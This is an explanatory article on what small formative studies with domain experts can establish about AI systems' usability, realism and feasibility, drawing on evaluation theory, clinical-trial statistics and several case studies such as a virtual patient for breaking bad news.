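# Small formative studies of AI systems with domain experts: what they can establish about usability, realism and feasibility

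## What is a formative expert study, and how does it differ from a confirmatory trial?

A formative expert study is a small, early test of an unfinished AI system with people skilled in the work it should support, such as six radiologists for a diagnostic aid or a few teachers for a tutoring program. These domain experts need not be the system's eventual users. They try it out or inspect it while the researchers watch, and the researchers then ask them what went wrong, what was missing and whether it seemed true to the job. The researchers want to learn what to change and whether they can run the next test. A confirmatory trial instead tests whether the system works better than the alternative.

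*An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News* (Hauck, Schell and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical formative study. The team built a simulated patient in virtual reality so that doctors could practise telling someone about a cancer diagnosis. A language model can generate the patient's replies, but this study used two scripts prepared in advance. Seven clinicians each had two conversations, one with the patient's facial emotion weak and one with it at full strength. They filled in questionnaires after each conversation and gave an interview at the end.

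The questionnaire averages hardly differed between the two versions, and the interviews were more useful. Only one of the seven participants noticed a difference in the patient's face, and four said independently that gestures and posture would improve realism more. The team plans to add body movement, strengthen the facial contrast, and then run a larger evaluation with medical students, the simulator's intended users.

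None of this shows whether the simulator makes doctors better at breaking bad news. That would require training one group of students with it and another in the usual way, then comparing how the two groups talk to patients.

### Formative and summative evaluation

The word "formative" comes from education. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that evaluation does the most good while a course can still be improved. The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in a 1967 essay (published in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* in 1972), in which he coined the terms "formative" and "summative". He distinguished the goal of evaluation from its roles. The goal is always to judge how good something is, and the logic is much the same for a coffee machine, the plans for a house or a school curriculum. The roles differ according to who needs the judgement and why.

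Scriven's example of the formative role is a team that is still writing a curriculum. The team might ask whether the course gets a particular distinction across to pupils, or whether it takes up too much teaching time. The answers stay inside the organisation and go into the next draft. In the summative role, the results go to people outside the project, and the evaluator helps school officials decide whether the finished curriculum is enough of an improvement on its rivals to justify the cost of introducing it. Scriven later wrote, in *Formative, Preformative, and Proformative Evaluation*, that formative evaluation is for improving the thing and summative evaluation gives a basis for decisions about it. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, recall the evaluation theorist Robert Stake's comparison, in which the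 cook tasting the soup is formative and the guests tasting it is summative.

Cronbach thought the formative role mattered more. Scriven disagreed, citing a set of successful but racist primary-school readers from the late 1950s, which schools dropped only after an unfavourable summative evaluation. An AI team can likewise improve its product through many rounds of expert feedback without anybody asking whether people should use it at all. Scriven also wanted different people in the two roles where possible, since an evaluator who comes to share a team's aims easily loses the independence that a final verdict needs. Hauck and colleagues evaluated a system they had built themselves, which is normal and probably efficient when the purpose is to improve it, but would be a weakness in a study meant to settle whether medical schools should buy it.

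Formative studies still need to be done carefully. Clinton and Hattie report that Scriven thought a careless formative evaluation gives a project bad directions halfway through, which can be expensive. He also described levels of formative work, starting with the author's own revisions, then criticism by colleagues, field trials that the developers support, trials at remote sites without the developers' help, and finally full evaluations in which outside experts run systematic experiments with end users. A laboratory session with a handful of clinicians is at a fairly low level, between criticism by colleagues and a supported field trial.

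### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Formative and summative describe a study's purpose. A separate distinction, from the statistics of drug trials, concerns how strong a conclusion the study can support. *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration shares with European and Japanese regulators, defines a confirmatory trial as an adequately controlled trial in which the researchers state their hypotheses in advance and then evaluate them. The researchers also have to estimate the size of the effect precisely enough to judge whether it matters to patients.

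Like a confirmatory trial, an exploratory trial needs clear objectives, but researchers may change its design as results come in and choose a hypothesis after seeing the data. The FDA therefore does not accept exploratory trials as formal proof that a treatment works, although they can add to the overall evidence. If a researcher looks through a dozen measures and tests the one with the largest difference, the test will often come out positive by chance. A successful prediction is stronger evidence when it was made beforehand, because it could have failed.

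The distinction between formative and summative studies is separate from the one between exploratory and confirmatory studies. People often conflate them because small early studies tend to be both formative and exploratory, while large late ones tend to be both summative and confirmatory. A company might run a large, carefully controlled experiment on two alarm designs purely to decide which one to build, which would be formative and confirmatory. A hospital might let five nurses try a finished product for a week before deciding whether to buy it, which would be summative in purpose but weak as inference. Horsky and Mamykina (2012), in *Summative Analyses*, slides for a workshop on the usability of health software, give four to six people as the usual scale for formative testing and about 20 for summative testing. Twenty people may be enough to check that a working prototype has no glaring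 faults, but they could confirm that it beats a rival only if the effect were very large.

The virtual patient study shows that a controlled comparison does not make a study confirmatory. Hauck and colleagues showed every clinician both conditions and varied the order so that it would not favour either one. But they had only seven participants and reported averages without any statistical test. The two scripts also differed a little in wording and voice, and several clinicians said these differences made one conversation feel more emotional. So the study did not confirm that a more expressive face helps.

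The study also did not confirm that a more expressive face makes no difference, even though the average realism score was 5.26 in both conditions. The FDA warns against treating a failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence. Showing equivalence requires stating beforehand the largest difference that would count as negligible, then collecting enough data to rule out anything larger.

### Four statistical terms

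A sample is the group of people a study includes, who stand in for a larger group the researchers care about. Seven clinicians can represent clinicians in general only to the extent that they resemble other clinicians. If the sample is unusual, adding more people of the same kind does not fix it.

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average, so a small one means the participants gave similar answers. Readers sometimes mistake it for a margin of error on the average.

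A confidence interval is closer to what most people mean by a margin of error. It gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The interval narrows as the sample grows, and with only a handful of participants it is often wide enough to include both a useful effect and no effect.

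Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. It rises with the number of participants and falls as their scores vary more. Planners of a confirmatory trial normally choose the smallest effect that would change what people should do, known as the minimum important difference, and work out how many participants they need to detect it. According to the FDA, they conventionally accept a 10 to 20% risk of missing such an effect (a power of 80 to 90%) and a risk of 5% or less of detecting an effect that doesn't exist.

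With those terms in place, the two kinds of study compare as follows.

| | Formative expert study | Confirmatory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out what to improve and how to run the next test | Find out whether the system works better than an alternative |
| Participants | Domain experts, who may never use the system in their own work | Target users, and often the patients or pupils their work affects |
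| Sample size | Usually a handful, up to about 20 | Whatever a power calculation requires |
| Changes to the system midway | Acceptable, and often the point, provided the researchers record them | Ruled out unless the study plan provides for them |
| Analysis | Observed problems, interview themes, descriptive averages | A test of the hypothesis in the plan, with a confidence interval for the effect |
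| Permitted conclusion | These experts met these problems, and the next test looks practicable or does not | In people like these, the system changed this outcome by about this much |

### Feasibility and pilot studies

Researchers also call small early studies "feasibility" or "pilot" studies, and for a long time they used both words loosely. In 2016, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues defined the two terms in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, which extended the CONSORT checklist for randomised trials to pilot and feasibility studies. Researchers use a feasibility study to find out whether a future trial can be done, whether it should be done and, if so, how. A pilot study has the same purpose, but researchers run the future trial, or part of it, on a smaller scale. Pilot studies are therefore one type of feasibility study.

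In *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) recount that they first tried to define feasibility and pilot studies as mutually exclusive, much as the UK's main public funder of health research did. Some of the researchers they surveyed objected. At an open meeting in Edinburgh, 14 of the 15 people who voted preferred wordings that let the terms overlap, and the group changed its mind.

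A pilot study tests the procedures for a planned trial. Lancaster (2015), in *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!*, mentions testing the questionnaires and the randomisation procedure, estimating how many people will agree to take part, checking whether participants accept the intervention, and choosing the main outcome to measure. Researchers also need a way to decide what happens next, and can set progression criteria, which are thresholds for going ahead, going ahead with changes, or stopping.

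Bond, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot and feasibility studies*, found that many papers seemed to use the word "pilot" because the study had limitations, such as too few participants or no power calculation, rather than because a larger study was planned. They also avoid the word "exploratory", because the UK's Medical Research Council left it out of its updated recommendations on complex interventions after a workshop debated the term. Some researchers had used it for underpowered studies written up much like full trials. That loose use is a reason to be careful with the word, but the FDA's narrower sense is still useful because readers can tell from it how the hypotheses came about.

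By these definitions the virtual patient study was formative and exploratory. It was not a pilot, because the researchers did not run a small version of a future trial. It could reasonably be called a feasibility study if a trial were the next step. For Bond and colleagues, feasibility work includes interviews about whether people would find a proposed service acceptable, and expert interviews can assess the same thing for an AI system.

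### Where an expert session falls in the evaluation of clinical AI

Researchers have proposed testing AI for healthcare in a sequence of stages similar to the phases of drug testing. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out this sequence in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, as part of DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for the first small studies of AI systems in patient care. They note that the field has no agreed names for the stages, so other researchers may divide them differently.

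The sequence starts with computer-only, or "in silico", evaluation, in which developers run the system on stored data and check its output against known answers. The next stage is silent, or shadow, evaluation, in which the system runs on real cases in the hospital but its output does not affect any decision. This stage can reveal dataset shift, where the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. Even small differences can change a system's performance a lot. Drug development has no equivalent stage, because researchers cannot test a drug on a patient without giving it to them.

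In early live evaluation, a small number of clinicians use the system's output to care for actual patients. Vasey and colleagues compare this stage with phase 1 and 2 drug trials and want researchers to look mainly at safety, usefulness and how people work with the system. They still class the stage as formative. A comparison group is optional, and the developers may modify the system during the study if they do so safely and report it. A large comparative trial follows, preferably with a fixed version of the system, and corresponds to phase 3. After release, the developers keep monitoring the system for problems, as drug companies do in phase 4.

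The laboratory session with experts is not a separate stage in this scheme, but it clearly belongs before live use, because Vasey and colleagues reserve the word "clinical" for the observation and treatment of actual patients and exclude simulations based on scenarios. When six radiologists work through invented or old cases in a meeting room, the session puts no patient at risk and provides no clinical evidence. Developers can hold it before or alongside silent evaluation.

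Several of the specialists who advised on DECIDE-AI saw a benefit in studying how people use a system before it reaches patients. The group thought that even thorough studies of this kind will not reveal every problem that arises in a live clinic, so researchers should keep studying users after the system is introduced there.

A training simulator has no patients at any stage, so the scheme fits it only by analogy. For the virtual patient, the closest equivalent to early live use would be a first course in which medical students train with it. The comparative trial would then test it against practice with actors, which Hauck and colleagues describe as the gold standard for this kind of training.

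## How is such a study run, and whose judgement does it collect?

A formative session with an expert is usually short. Hauck and colleagues spent about 30 minutes with each of the seven clinicians who tried their virtual cancer patient. Each session included a consent form, two scenes in virtual reality, several questionnaires and an interview. The study is a good one to follow from start to finish because it contains most of the usual steps.

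### Seven clinicians and two scenes

Three of the clinicians worked in gynaecology, two in oncology, one in emergency care and one in a specialist lung centre. Hauck and colleagues call them experienced, which fits the group's average of 21 years in practice but not every member, since the range was one to 45 years. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated their experience of breaking bad news at 6 on average, and their experience of virtual reality at 2. Hauck and colleagues do not report how they approached the clinicians or whether anyone declined.

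The team wanted to know whether a more expressive face makes the patient seem more real and the patient's feelings easier to read. Their animation software takes speech and an emotion label, such as sadness or fear, and moves the face to match. One setting, from 0 to 1, controls how strongly the emotion shows. In trial runs the face hardly moved below 0.6, and 1.0 was the highest setting that did not distort it, so the team used 0.6 for the weak version and 1.0 for the strong one.

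In a within-subjects design, every participant sees both versions. This suits studies with few available participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. Seven people cannot split evenly between the two possible orders, but that hardly matters at this scale. Both scenes concerned a diagnosis of lung cancer and followed SPIKES, a six-step protocol that doctors use for giving bad news.

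After each scene, the clinicians filled in one questionnaire on how realistic the virtual human seemed and another on how believable its emotions were. At the end, they completed the System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard set of ten statements about ease of use, scored from 0 to 100. Because they completed it only once, the average of 76 applies to the whole set-up, including the headset and the buttons, and can't be used to compare the two faces.

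In the closing interview, the researchers asked the clinicians what differences they had noticed between the scenes, what they would expect from a communication simulator, whether cancer was an appropriate subject, how useful the system would be for medical students, and what other criticisms or suggestions they had. The team drew four themes from the answers.

The first theme was acceptance of the system. All seven clinicians said they would have welcomed it as students, though several wanted it to supplement human teaching and thought students should practise alone and then get feedback from an experienced doctor. The second was how the clinicians perceived the patient's emotions, which they inferred mainly from the wording and the voice. One complained that apart from blinking the patient showed "no facial expression and no body language". The third was the choice of scenario. The clinicians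 found lung cancer suitable because everyone immediately understands what it means, and because it affects a patient's family, career and plans.

The fourth theme was suggestions. Besides body movement, the clinicians asked for crying, long silences, agitation and shock. Several found the strict alternation of question and answer less natural than a real consultation, in which people pause, interrupt and talk over each other.

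### A recorded conversation

That last complaint arose at least in part because the clinicians never spoke to the virtual patient. When they pressed a button on the controller, they heard a recording of the doctor's next line, followed by the patient's recorded answer. Their only influence on the conversation was choosing when to move on.

In the full system, software turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes the patient's reply and chooses a matching emotion, and a speech program reads the reply aloud while the animation software moves the face. For the study, the two scripts replaced the language model, and the team prepared the voices with a commercial speech generator.

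The team had good reasons to use a fixed script. A language model words its replies differently each time, so in live conversations no two clinicians would have met quite the same patient, and a difference in their ratings might have come from the wording. Speech recognition errors would have added more variation. A fixed script removes both problems, and the team wrote two so that nobody had to sit through the same conversation twice.

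The script also prevented the study from testing the most novel part of the system. The clinicians could not judge whether the language model stays in character, how long it takes to answer, or how the patient reacts to a clumsy or evasive doctor. *MedEasy* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of another simulated patient, lists faults that a live model may show. It may reveal information too early, leave out a detail the student asked for, contradict the written case, or agree too readily with whatever the student suggests. Agreeing too readily would be serious in a simulator for breaking bad news, since a patient who accepts everything calmly gives the student little to practise on. None of these faults can appear unexpectedly in a script that the team wrote beforehand.

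The clinicians also did not practise anything themselves. Hauck and colleagues describe the simulation as a demonstrator, and the clinicians judged its value for training after watching it.

### Other ways to run a session

Alvarado, Magee and colleagues, in *Formative Usability Testing of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*, instead tested a working AI tool with all its errors. The tool examines scanned slides of skin cancer, takes measurements, and pre-fills the pathologist's report. After a demonstration, twelve pathologists from seven UK hospitals each reported one cancer case while thinking aloud. The researchers filmed these sessions and held a short interview after each one.

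When participants think aloud, researchers can see where they get stuck and hear why. In this study, the researchers found that pathologists had to click an X to confirm an entry, although most people read an X as "delete". They also found that the cursor jumped while participants were typing and that some corrections reverted to the AI's original entry. Participants kept needing reminders of how to draw and edit lines, which they might not have thought to mention in a questionnaire.

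Alvarado and colleagues also hoped to learn whether pathologists would accept such an assistant in their daily work, but the tool's errors made this hard to judge. It had measured a margin on an image that contained no cancer, and many of the places it marked as possible nerve invasion contained no nerve. The pathologists talked about these mistakes and said much less about whether a report filled in by AI would be useful in general. Hauck and colleagues, by contrast, used a script, so clinicians considered the idea of an AI patient without encountering its faults and may not approve of a live one.

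A third design divides the work between two groups. Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, built a web tool in which medical students question a simulated patient about their symptoms in a chat window. Five students each did four set tasks: writing a patient case by hand, having the AI generate one, sorting cases into folders and interviewing a patient. Set tasks ensure that everyone tries each main function, including those they might have skipped if left to explore. The students then filled in the SUS and answered open questions. Their main complaint was that the exercise ended without a summary or feedback on how they had done.

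Four hospital doctors then judged how well the language models played a patient. Each doctor held three live conversations of two to five minutes, each with a different model, and rated each one on seven statements, for example that the patient's symptoms were coherent. Dividing the judgements between students and doctors was sensible, because students know whether a tool suits their studies and practising doctors know how patients talk. The comparison between models was weaker, because the doctors knew which model they were talking to and each model always played the same case. A difference in ratings between two models could just as well come from the difference between pneumonia and a skin infection.

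Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, relied mainly on interviews while developing PeteChat, an AI tutor for a university programming course. They held four sessions of 45 to 60 minutes with two teaching assistants, an interface design specialist and a software developer. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer had a prepared list of topics but could follow up on whatever came up. They wrote a different list for each role. They asked the teaching assistants what students struggle with and had them rate sample answers for accuracy. The design specialist gave first impressions of the screen and pointed out that newcomers did not know what to ask.

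Matching the questions to each person's knowledge probably lets a study learn more from four people than a uniform list would, but nobody can check the design specialist's opinion against a second design specialist's. A bigger problem, discussed below, is that the developer was also on the team that built PeteChat.

### From recordings to findings

An hour-long interview produces many pages of text, which researchers condense by coding. They attach short labels (codes) to passages and group related codes into themes. Researchers may choose the codes in advance or derive them from the transcript. Gao and colleagues did both. Two researchers started with codes based on their interview questions, added new ones as they read, and wrote rules for what each code includes and excludes.

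Hauck and colleagues used qualitative content analysis, a method from the psychologist Philipp Mayring in which researchers sort text into categories according to explicit rules. Their four themes closely match the interview topics. This is normal for the method, but it means the themes mostly reflect what the researchers decided to ask. Points that several people raise without prompting are more interesting, such as the remarks about gestures and posture that four clinicians made independently.

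Two people can code the same passage differently, so careful teams have a second person code part of the material and measure how well the two agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Li and colleagues coded 284 messages between students and an early version of PeteChat. A second coder checked 60 of them, and kappa was 0.82, which is high. For the four expert sessions, the first author summarised each session and went through the summaries with a colleague. They did not measure agreement for these sessions because they considered the sample too small and the roles too different for a reliability figure to make sense. In the study by Elhilali and colleagues, a single author did the thematic analysis of the students' comments.

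Relying on one analyst is risky because analysts can find different problems in the same sessions. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems they reported, only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one.

This variation between analysts is called the "evaluator effect". Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of it in *The evaluator effect* (2003), covering thinking aloud and two methods that need no test users. In heuristic evaluation, a specialist checks an interface against general design principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, the evaluator goes through a task step by step and asks whether a user would know what to do. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and none of the three methods was consistently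 better than the others. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Hertzum and Jacobsen blame vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem.

Usability professionals can disagree about which problems matter most. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave recordings of tests with five users to 19 experienced usability professionals. Nine of them watched sessions led by a moderator. On average, each of the nine reported a third of the problems the group reported, and half of those that at least one of them considered critical or serious. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% were considered critical by one person and minor by another.

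Some of this disagreement may come from how problems are counted. Whoever measures the overlap has to decide whether "the menu is confusing" and "the user could not find the export function" describe one problem or two, and people decide this differently. But even if the real overlap is somewhat larger, one analyst's list is a sample of the problems on the recording, and a second analyst would very likely add to it. Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators, which costs little compared with recruiting more clinicians.

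Domain experts' ratings vary in the same way. The four doctors in the study by Elhilali and colleagues barely agreed on how the three models ranked. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.19, depending on the statement, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The most lenient doctor gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 and the strictest 3.8. With four raters, replacing one person could change the order of the models.

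### How many interviews are enough?

Researchers have long justified the size of an interview study by thematic saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up nothing new. In 2006, Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson reexamined 60 interviews with women in two West African countries. They found they had reached saturation within the first twelve interviews, and that the basic elements of the broadest themes were present after six. Many researchers have since cited twelve, or even six, as a target sample size.

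Saturation ties the sample size to something observable. A team can count the new codes from each interview and stop when the count drops to zero, and readers can check the count. But Guest and colleagues asked a fairly uniform group the same set of questions, and they warned that varied groups or broader subjects would need more interviews. Saturation also depends on how finely a researcher codes, since someone who uses a few broad categories will stop finding new ones early.

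In 2016, Kirsti Malterud and two colleagues proposed an alternative called information power. The more relevant information the participants hold, the fewer of them a study needs, so no fixed number suits every study. A small sample may be enough when the aim is narrow, the participants have exactly the experience in question, an established theory guides the study, the interviews are rich, and the researchers analyse a few cases in depth instead of comparing many. The weakness of this view is that it sets no threshold, so a team that could recruit only five people can usually find a reason why those five were informative enough.

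The two views lead to similar doubts about the seven interviews by Hauck and colleagues. The researchers do not report tracking new codes, so there is no evidence of saturation. The clinicians' extensive knowledge of giving bad news adds to the study's information power, but each interview had to cover five topics in a half-hour session that also included two scenes and all the questionnaires. Seven people may well have been enough to learn that voice and posture matter to clinicians, since several raised these points independently. A few minutes with each clinician provides little evidence about how useful the system would be for students.

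Li and colleagues justify their four sessions by pointing to expert usability evaluation, where a few evaluators typically find most of the problems. That argument applies to interface faults, which any competent evaluator might notice, but not to the teaching assistants' views on how students use AI for homework, which might have been different in another course.

More interviews would not help if the participants were the wrong people. A team building a tool for students could interview clinicians until nothing new came up and still not know what students think of it.

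### Experts judging on behalf of students

Experts are better placed than students to judge whether a simulated patient reacts to a cancer diagnosis as a real patient would, since a second-year medical student may never have seen anyone receive such a diagnosis. But experts are not especially good at predicting whether students would find the simulator confusing, frightening or useful.

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, a problem psychologists call the curse of knowledge or the curse of expertise. The e-learning company OpenSesame describes an experiment from the late 1990s in which Pamela Hinds asked people to estimate how long beginners would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time.

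Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, observed the effect as it developed. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the right answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each answer without having studied it. They repeated this with the same questions until they had done it three times. By the third round they could answer 88% of the questions, up from 43%, but they overestimated other students' knowledge by 12 percentage points, up from 9. They also became worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. The correlation between their estimates and the true difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

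These changes are small, and trivia questions are a long way from medical training, but the explanation is more useful. Before studying, students could take their own struggle with a question as a sign that others would struggle too. After studying, every question felt easy, so they no longer had that sign. Tullis and Feder conclude that experts misjudge novices because they no longer have good clues to what novices find hard. In their experiments, making people rely less on their own knowledge did not help. A doctor who has given bad news for 20 years probably has the same trouble judging how hard a simulated consultation would be for a novice.

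Even teachers, who watch beginners all day, can misjudge which mistakes are common. In *Novice Java Programming Mistakes*, Brown and Altadmri (2017) asked 76 educators to rate how common 18 beginner mistakes in Java were, then compared the ratings with a large set of records of what students at many institutions had actually done. The average correlation was 0.50, so the educators did know something, but one of about average accuracy put the most common mistake, mismatched brackets, in joint thirteenth place. The educators agreed only weakly with each other, which surprised Brown and Altadmri, and those with more years of teaching were no more accurate than the rest.

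Tullis and Feder cite earlier research in which warnings, rewards for accuracy and instructions to take the other person's perspective all failed to remove the bias. But in *Four Secrets to Lift the Curse of Expertise*, the science writer Annie Murphy Paul describes a study in which programmers better estimated how long a novice would need after recalling learning to program themselves, and another in which listing the hurdles beginners face made experts more realistic. These findings may be compatible, because a general reminder to think like a beginner gives an expert no new information, while a specific memory or a list of hurdles does. Paul also notes that people with intermediate knowledge can be more helpful to beginners than experts are, which suggests that the clinician with one year of experience was an especially valuable participant.

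By this reasoning, when the seven clinicians said they would have welcomed the simulator as students, they were at least thinking back to their own training. But most of them had trained long ago, and they were imagining their younger selves while already having a doctor's knowledge.

Using experts in place of students may be less of a problem for short tasks. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) covers the reverse situation, in which researchers test students to draw conclusions about professionals. It includes the argument that novices and experts differ mainly in long work on large, difficult problems, and much less in the short tasks typical of experiments. If so, a clinician would notice a badly placed button about as well as a student would. But the review also describes a short debugging task in which skilled programmers were faster, found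 the bug more often and hardly ever introduced new ones. As a rough rule, experts might stand in for students when judging the mechanics of a tool, but be much less reliable when judging how hard the learning will be.

It is safer to ask the students themselves. Gao and colleagues interviewed 12 medical students, ran design workshops with them, and then tested the resulting system with 12 others, who had no suggestions of their own in it to defend. This second group valued being able to repeat a case, questioned the system's marking criteria, and pointed out actions they wanted to take but could not.

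Learners' opinions vary too. In *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training*, 14 of 25 students said the simulated patients did not feel realistic. The medical students and junior doctors in *Evaluating Perceptions of AI-Simulated Patients* considered theirs a useful addition to practising with each other. The systems and questions differed, so the results do not conflict, but researchers could not have inferred either group's view from a panel of senior clinicians.

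### Volunteers, colleagues and insiders

People who agree to take part in a small study differ from those who don't, and they often already know the researchers. Elhilali and colleagues contacted nine medical students in their own social network to help define what the tool should do, and two took part. Those two may have been the most interested or the least busy.

One of the experts interviewed for PeteChat was a developer on the team, who said that two technical features of the prototype were already strengths. Li and colleagues disclose the conflict of interest and treat the session as a stakeholder's reflection, not as independent evaluation. Yet their summary of all four sessions recommends preserving the platform's "current strengths" and names the same two features. The developer may be right about them, but in this part of the study the praise came from someone who had helped build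 the system.

Outside participants bring comparisons that insiders may not think of. Pathologists at a single hospital, all experienced with digital slides, helped develop the tool that Alvarado and colleagues tested. When the researchers took it to seven hospitals, some participants compared it with the image viewers they used at work and missed being able to rotate an image or see two at once. Those who already worked with digital slides were especially likely to find that checking the AI's entries slowed them down.

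*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why experts join. It is an ethnography, in which a researcher joins a group and records how its members work. The first author spent 12 weeks with three developers who were building a chatbot to advise university lecturers on their teaching. The experts were teaching consultants at the same university. They took part out of curiosity, for the pay, and above all because they trusted colleagues at their own institution. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. One hoped to recommend the finished tool to lecturers and liked being able to say that the designers were acquaintances.

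Such people may judge a system kindly. Szymanski and colleagues documented the motives but did not measure any effect on ratings, so the size of the bias is unknown, and it may not always be large. One of their experts was a self-described AI sceptic who was glad to be invited for that reason, and the clinicians in the virtual patient study had so little experience of virtual reality that they were probably not enthusiasts for it. A team can reduce the risk by inviting a few sceptics and recruiting beyond its own institution.

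The ethnography also shows that keeping experts involved over a longer period is hard. To collect examples of good advice, the team had 18 experts type replies to a simulated lecturer. They produced more than 130 conversations, but the lecturer's questions became repetitive, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time. The same expert was uneasy about handing over "tips and tricks" to a system that might one day do the job instead.

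The team then held three workshops, each with two experts, to work on criteria that a second language model would use to judge the chatbot's answers. Several experts lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria, and tended to fall back on what they would want from the chatbot. They asked for the material in advance and for a way to edit a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed.

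To rate the chatbot's answers, each expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it. This was so tedious that the developers took over the rating, reasoning that after the workshops they knew roughly how an expert would decide. They also used the second language model in the experts' place, adjusting its instructions until its rankings came closer to the ratings that the experts and developers had given.

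## What can a few experts establish about usability?

Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular people can reach particular goals with a system in a particular setting. Showing a system to a few experts is a good way to find usability problems to fix, but a poor way to measure how usable the system is.

One person is enough to show that a usability problem exists. If one person misread the X button in the pathology tool, that would show that the button can mislead people, but not how many. A usability score is meant to describe everyone who might use the system, so its usefulness depends on how many people took part and how well they represent the rest.

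### The arithmetic of finding problems

The usual justification for testing with very few people comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993). Nielsen and Landauer reanalysed eleven evaluations of office software, telephone services and other systems to predict how many of a system's problems a team would find with a given number of users or evaluators. In five of the evaluations, researchers had watched people use the system, and in the other six, evaluators had inspected it against design principles.

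Suppose a system has N problems, and one person has a probability λ (lambda) of revealing an average one. The probability that this person misses it is 1 − λ. If the second person's session does not depend on the first, both miss it with probability (1 − λ) × (1 − λ), and i people all miss it with probability (1 − λ)^i. So at least one of them reveals it with probability 1 − (1 − λ)^i. Multiplying by the number of problems gives the number a team should expect to find:

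Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i)

Across the evaluations, λ, the share of problems that one person reveals, averaged 0.31. At that rate, the first person reveals 31% of the problems, the second adds 21 percentage points, the third 15, the fourth 10 and the fifth 7, for a total of 84%. The gains shrink because each new person runs into more problems that the team has already seen.

But λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and the result for five people depends heavily on it.

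| Evaluation | λ | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated office system, user test | 0.12 | 12% | 47% | 72% | 85% |
| Average of the evaluations | 0.31 | 31% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| Telephone banking, inspected by people with expertise in both usability and telephone interfaces | 0.58 | 58% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Nielsen and Landauer treated a spreadsheet, a word processor, a file system and other programs as one office system. Fifteen people revealed 145 problems, 76 of which came up with only one person. Since more than half came up only once, there were probably others that did not come up at all. The fitted formula gives an estimated total of 166 problems, of which five people would have found fewer than half. An open-ended AI assistant is probably more like this office system than like a telephone menu, since two people can use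 the assistant for an hour and hardly touch the same functions.

Three groups of evaluators inspected the telephone banking system separately, and those with more relevant expertise found more of its 16 problems. On average, one person without usability training found 22% of them, one usability specialist found 41%, and one specialist in both usability and this kind of interface found 60%. The formula fitted to the untrained group also levelled off at about 12 problems, so five untrained evaluators would find about eight. Five usability specialists would find 14 or 15, and five specialists in both would find nearly all 16.

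Most domain experts who evaluate AI systems belong with the untrained group, since an oncologist knows a lot about cancer consultations but usually little about interface design. If a team asks such an expert to list a prototype's faults, the list will be short. In most formative sessions, the expert has the easier job of running into problems while researchers watch. In these sessions, λ is the chance that the participant meets a problem multiplied by the chance that the observer recognises it, so the evaluator effect lowers λ. In earlier work on thinking aloud, Nielsen found a correlation of 0.76 between how well researchers conducted a test and how many problems they found.

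After two or more sessions, a team can estimate λ, the average share of problems that one participant reveals, and N, the total number of problems, from its own data instead of borrowing λ from another project. Suppose one participant reveals 10 problems on average and a pair reveals 16. Then λ is 2 − 16/10, or 0.4, and N is 10/0.4, or 25, so nine problems remain to be found. With only two or three participants, these estimates are very rough. Nielsen and Landauer found that the typical error in N was 21% of the observed total with four people, 11% with five and 9% with six. They also found that the formula tends to underestimate N slightly, so it is safer to read the result as at least nine remaining problems.

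Few published expert studies of AI systems report this calculation, although it needs only a table of which participants encountered which problems. Hauck and colleagues give counts for only a few of their clinicians' remarks, so readers cannot estimate how many new suggestions an eighth clinician would have added.

### Five users, once or several times

Nielsen and Landauer's estimates of the best number of test users were all above five: 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one. They weighed the cost of each extra session against the value of the problems it would reveal. The ratio of benefit to cost was highest at about four users in their medium example, but further sessions were still worth more than they cost.

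The well-known advice to test with five users comes from Nielsen's column *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000). Nielsen used the average λ of 31% to argue that five people find about 85% of the problems and that further tests mostly repeat what the team has already seen. He granted that finding every problem would take at least 15 people, but recommended spending the same money on three tests with five people each and fixing the design between them.

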